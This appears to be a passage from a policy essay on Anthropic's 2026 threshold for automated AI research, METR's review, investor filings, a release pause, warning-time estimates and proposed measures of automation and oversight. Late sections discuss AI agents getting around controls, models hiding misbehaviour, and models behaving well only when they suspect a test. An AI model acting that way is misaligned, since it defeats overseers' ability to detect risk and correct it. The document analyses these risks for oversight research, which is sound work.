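The clearest test of a threshold so far took place at Anthropic in 2026. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. In February 2026, Anthropic still believed that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming hard and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

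Anthropic had sensibly promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, instead of arguing over whether each model had crossed the line. The precaution was easy enough to take while the answer was still uncertain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report but found the evidence for it inadequate, though Anthropic had also shown METR a private supplement.

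Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new threshold was AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. Anthropic's staff felt several times more productive that spring, so the company might already have crossed the threshold if it had meant productivity.

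By July, Anthropic was comparing progress with the pace it would have expected without much help from AI. This is a better comparison, because hiring alone could speed up progress without bringing AI any closer to replacing researchers. But Anthropic has to estimate this hypothetical pace, whereas the pace from 2018 to 2024, the earlier baseline, is on record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

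That report, which covered models up to 15 July, put the speed-up below two in public and only just below two in private. SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was under the threshold. Brinsa adds that the company thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low.

In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. But Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of its policy and METR's wider assessment.

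These views are closer than they sound. The review was about 15 July, while Cotra wrote in November with evidence up to October. A company could easily have been just below the threshold in summer and past it by autumn. The main problem is that the estimates were so uncertain. Reasonable changes to the method can move a figure like METR's 1.97 by far more than the 0.03 that separates it from two. With an estimate that close, the threshold is about as likely to have been crossed as not, and a company can't decide what to do from the number alone. A threshold needs a rule for doubtful cases, and the safer rule is to act unless the company can show that it is still below the threshold.

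Anthropic's own position changed quickly that autumn, mostly in documents for investors. Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in time, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
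| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build |

The last of these is a striking statement for a financial filing. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A company can be liable for misleading investors, which may be why Anthropic made its plainest statement in the prospectus.

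Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, so waiting for proof would mean acting after the event. Deciding on the basis of expected models avoids that delay, but outsiders can examine a measurement more easily than an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Still, it erred on the side of declaring the threshold met, whereas a cynic would have expected a company about to sell shares to do the opposite.

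### What followed the crossing

Anthropic's plan for this situation is mainly to watch more closely. It intends to record all critical activity in AI development, which it calls "eyes on everything", and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have harmful aims, and more reports with outside review. Anthropic has stronger recommendations for the whole industry, but it says it can't commit to following them on its own.

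So meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. In April it added to the policy that it may pause development whenever it sees fit, but it didn't commit to doing so. On 10 November Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. In October it had promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If it meets that date, the framework will arrive about nine weeks after the company declared that the pace had reached its warning level.

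Then, on 30 November, Anthropic went beyond its plan. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause is a real cost for a company that earns its money from models, but it shouldn't count as a success for the threshold, since the policy didn't require it.

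The pause may also miss the main danger. Keeping a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but the threshold is about what models do inside the company. An unreleased model can still write code and run experiments for its successor. Anthropic had already done something similar on a smaller scale in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but wasn't slowing development broadly.

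### How long a warning lasts

Whether the eleven weeks of METR's study at Anthropic were fast depends on how quickly the models are changing. Suppose a threshold sits one doubling of the time horizon before some dangerous level of ability, and the doubling takes 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Eleven weeks is 77 days, and

77 / 110 = 70%

of the warning is gone when the review ends. The company has about 33 days left to decide what to do and do it.

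A review is only part of the delay. In general, the time left to act is

time left = n × T − delay

where n is the number of doublings between the threshold and the danger, T is the time each doubling takes, and the delay covers measuring, reviewing and deciding. Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July, and the company declared the threshold met on 10 November, 118 days later. With one doubling of warning, that would have been eight days too late. To leave six months for action after the same delay, the threshold would have to sit about 2.7 doublings before the danger.

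The comparison is a little unfair to METR, which was studying the whole question of acceleration and had never had such access before. A second review could go faster. Anthropic's judgement in November also drew on more recent evidence than July's. And nobody knows how many doublings separate any threshold from danger, or whether doublings of the time horizon are the right unit. But the calculation also leaves out that T, the doubling time, shrinks if AI speeds up AI research. If T fell by half, a doubling would take 55 days, and an eleven-week review would outlast it by three weeks. A margin that looked comfortable when the company chose it would then disappear as research accelerated, which is what the threshold is meant to detect.

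One answer is for companies to wait during the review. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that they wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An eleven-week review would fit within 90 days but not 60. The wait would help much more than a pause in releases, because it applies to the company's own use of the model. Another answer is to measure continuously, so that reviewers already have months of data when they start and don't have to request it.

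### Measuring how far research is automated

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a day-and-a-half workshop that looked at what such data could settle. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes two camps among participants with strong views. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Both accepted that companies were already using their best models to build better ones.

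More data might not get the two camps to agree, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Suppose AI does its share of the work ten times faster than people. One camp thinks automation will stop at 80% of the work, which by Amdahl's law would make research 3.6 times faster. The other thinks it will reach 100%, which would make research ten times faster. Both camps predict the same speed-up until automation reaches 80%, so a figure like Anthropic's 26%, or even 60%, can't show which camp is right.

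Evidence about particular kinds of work should be more useful than the total. Toner and colleagues distinguish the tasks of research engineers, such as writing code and keeping experiments running, from those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas get computing power. People who expect a plateau can accept almost any progress on engineering tasks, but they would have more trouble explaining AI that kept improving at scientists' tasks and took them over in practice.

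Toner and colleagues recommend collecting broad measures of AI's abilities, benchmarks of the skills that AI research needs, and signs of how far automation has gone inside companies. Outsiders have the least access to the last of these. When their workshop report came out in January 2026, nearly all such information came from patchy, voluntary disclosures, and the first transparency laws for advanced AI did not focus on it.

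*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a list of specific measures. Some need only figures a company already has, such as the number of researchers, how it divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of wages. If AI is replacing researchers, spending should shift from salaries to computing. Other measures take more effort, such as recording how researchers spend their time, which decisions they leave to AI, and what AI systems have permission to do. The most demanding include running controlled trials that compare people with AI and re-examining old work to find errors that reviewers missed.

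Much of the list concerns what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by increasing the need for oversight and reducing people's ability to provide it. If Anthropic's engineers once read all their new code and read no faster now, they can read only an eighth of it after the eightfold rise in output. Engineers who no longer write code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

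But automation can narrow the gap too. AI agents leave extensive records of what they do, and a company can monitor them continuously, which few employees would accept. Automated reviewers may also become better than human ones. Whether the gap is growing therefore has to be measured rather than assumed from the volume of code.

Chan and colleagues warn against relying on any one measure. A company might shrink its research staff because of automation or because it is short of money. More use of AI for important decisions could be harmless if AI makes them well, and a rise in defects could simply mean people are looking harder, but if both rise together, there is good reason to worry. Companies won't want to publish some of these figures, so Chan and colleagues suggest giving them confidentially to governments or auditors, who could release totals for the industry.

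They would also have companies compare automation in safety research with automation elsewhere. Safety work is harder to score, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour, so AI could speed up work on new abilities more than work on safety. A single acceleration factor like Anthropic's can't show that difference.

### A sign for each condition

The power-tool view has five conditions, and one sign can't cover all of them. The threshold that Anthropic says it has met concerns only self-improvement. Here is a sign for each, mostly adapted from the measures that Chan and colleagues propose:

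| Condition | Sign that it is failing | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person sets the goal | AI starts research projects that nobody asked for and gets computing power for them | People chose the goal for Bun and for the Riemann proof |
| Checking is cheaper than producing | A growing share of serious errors gets past every reviewer | Fine where tests or formal proofs exist. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents |
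| The pair beats the system alone | In a controlled trial, AI alone does as well as researchers with AI | Already failing on average in published experiments on other work. In April, Anthropic's researchers still seemed to choose next steps better than Claude |
| No contrary aims | AI agents get around controls more often, per million actions | Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" in August |
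| No self-improvement without people | AI completes a rising share of research tasks with no human involvement | None at Anthropic in August, though Claude led about a quarter of the work |

The sign for the first condition is the easiest to fake. A company can have a person click "approve" on every project an AI suggests, and its records will still show people setting all the goals. A better record would include how often that person rejects a project.

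The third sign deserves more attention than it gets. Comparing AI alone with people who use AI would show directly whether the person still improves the result. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the comparison would also avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's trial of programmers. A company could, for example, commit now to telling the government within a week if AI alone matches its own researchers on month-long projects. Such trials would be slow and expensive, and they would need projects whose outcomes somebody can judge.

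The sign for contrary aims is the most worrying one to depend on, because a count of incidents includes only those that somebody detected, and a system good at getting around controls would keep the count low. People do catch some incidents and respond, as Anthropic's higher estimate followed recent cybersecurity incidents.

### What outsiders can't see

Most of these signs would appear first in models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration could look like a single jump to someone who sees only the public models. METR included unreleased models by dating each one from the day most employees could use it, which outsiders don't normally learn. But METR did not test those models itself.

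Toner and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which research speeds up enormously in secret and the public notices nothing until the resulting systems start acting in the outside world. Thresholds tied to a model's release would give no warning.

Redaction is the next obstacle. Anthropic removed forecasts for future models from METR's study, and those forecasts are close to what a reader would need to check the company's November decision, which was based on expected models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. But if the company is right that the details would help its rivals, publishing everything could speed up the process that people want to watch. Giving a regulator confidential access would avoid that, provided the regulator had people who could understand the material. METR could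 at least disclose where Anthropic had removed something important, which most outside reviewers of a company can't do.

The last obstacle is that a model that detects a safety test may behave well for the length of the test. Its score would then fall on the safe side of a threshold without showing how the model behaves in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor, and that models often suspect they are in a test.

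This affects some signs more than others. Suspecting a test doesn't help a model prove a theorem, so a high score on a test of ability is still good evidence that the ability exists. A low score is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because the model might have held back. Tests of contrary aims are affected most, because a model hiding such aims would also behave well. Records of what agents do in real work are harder to game, but only as long as the model can't tell which of its actions somebody will check.
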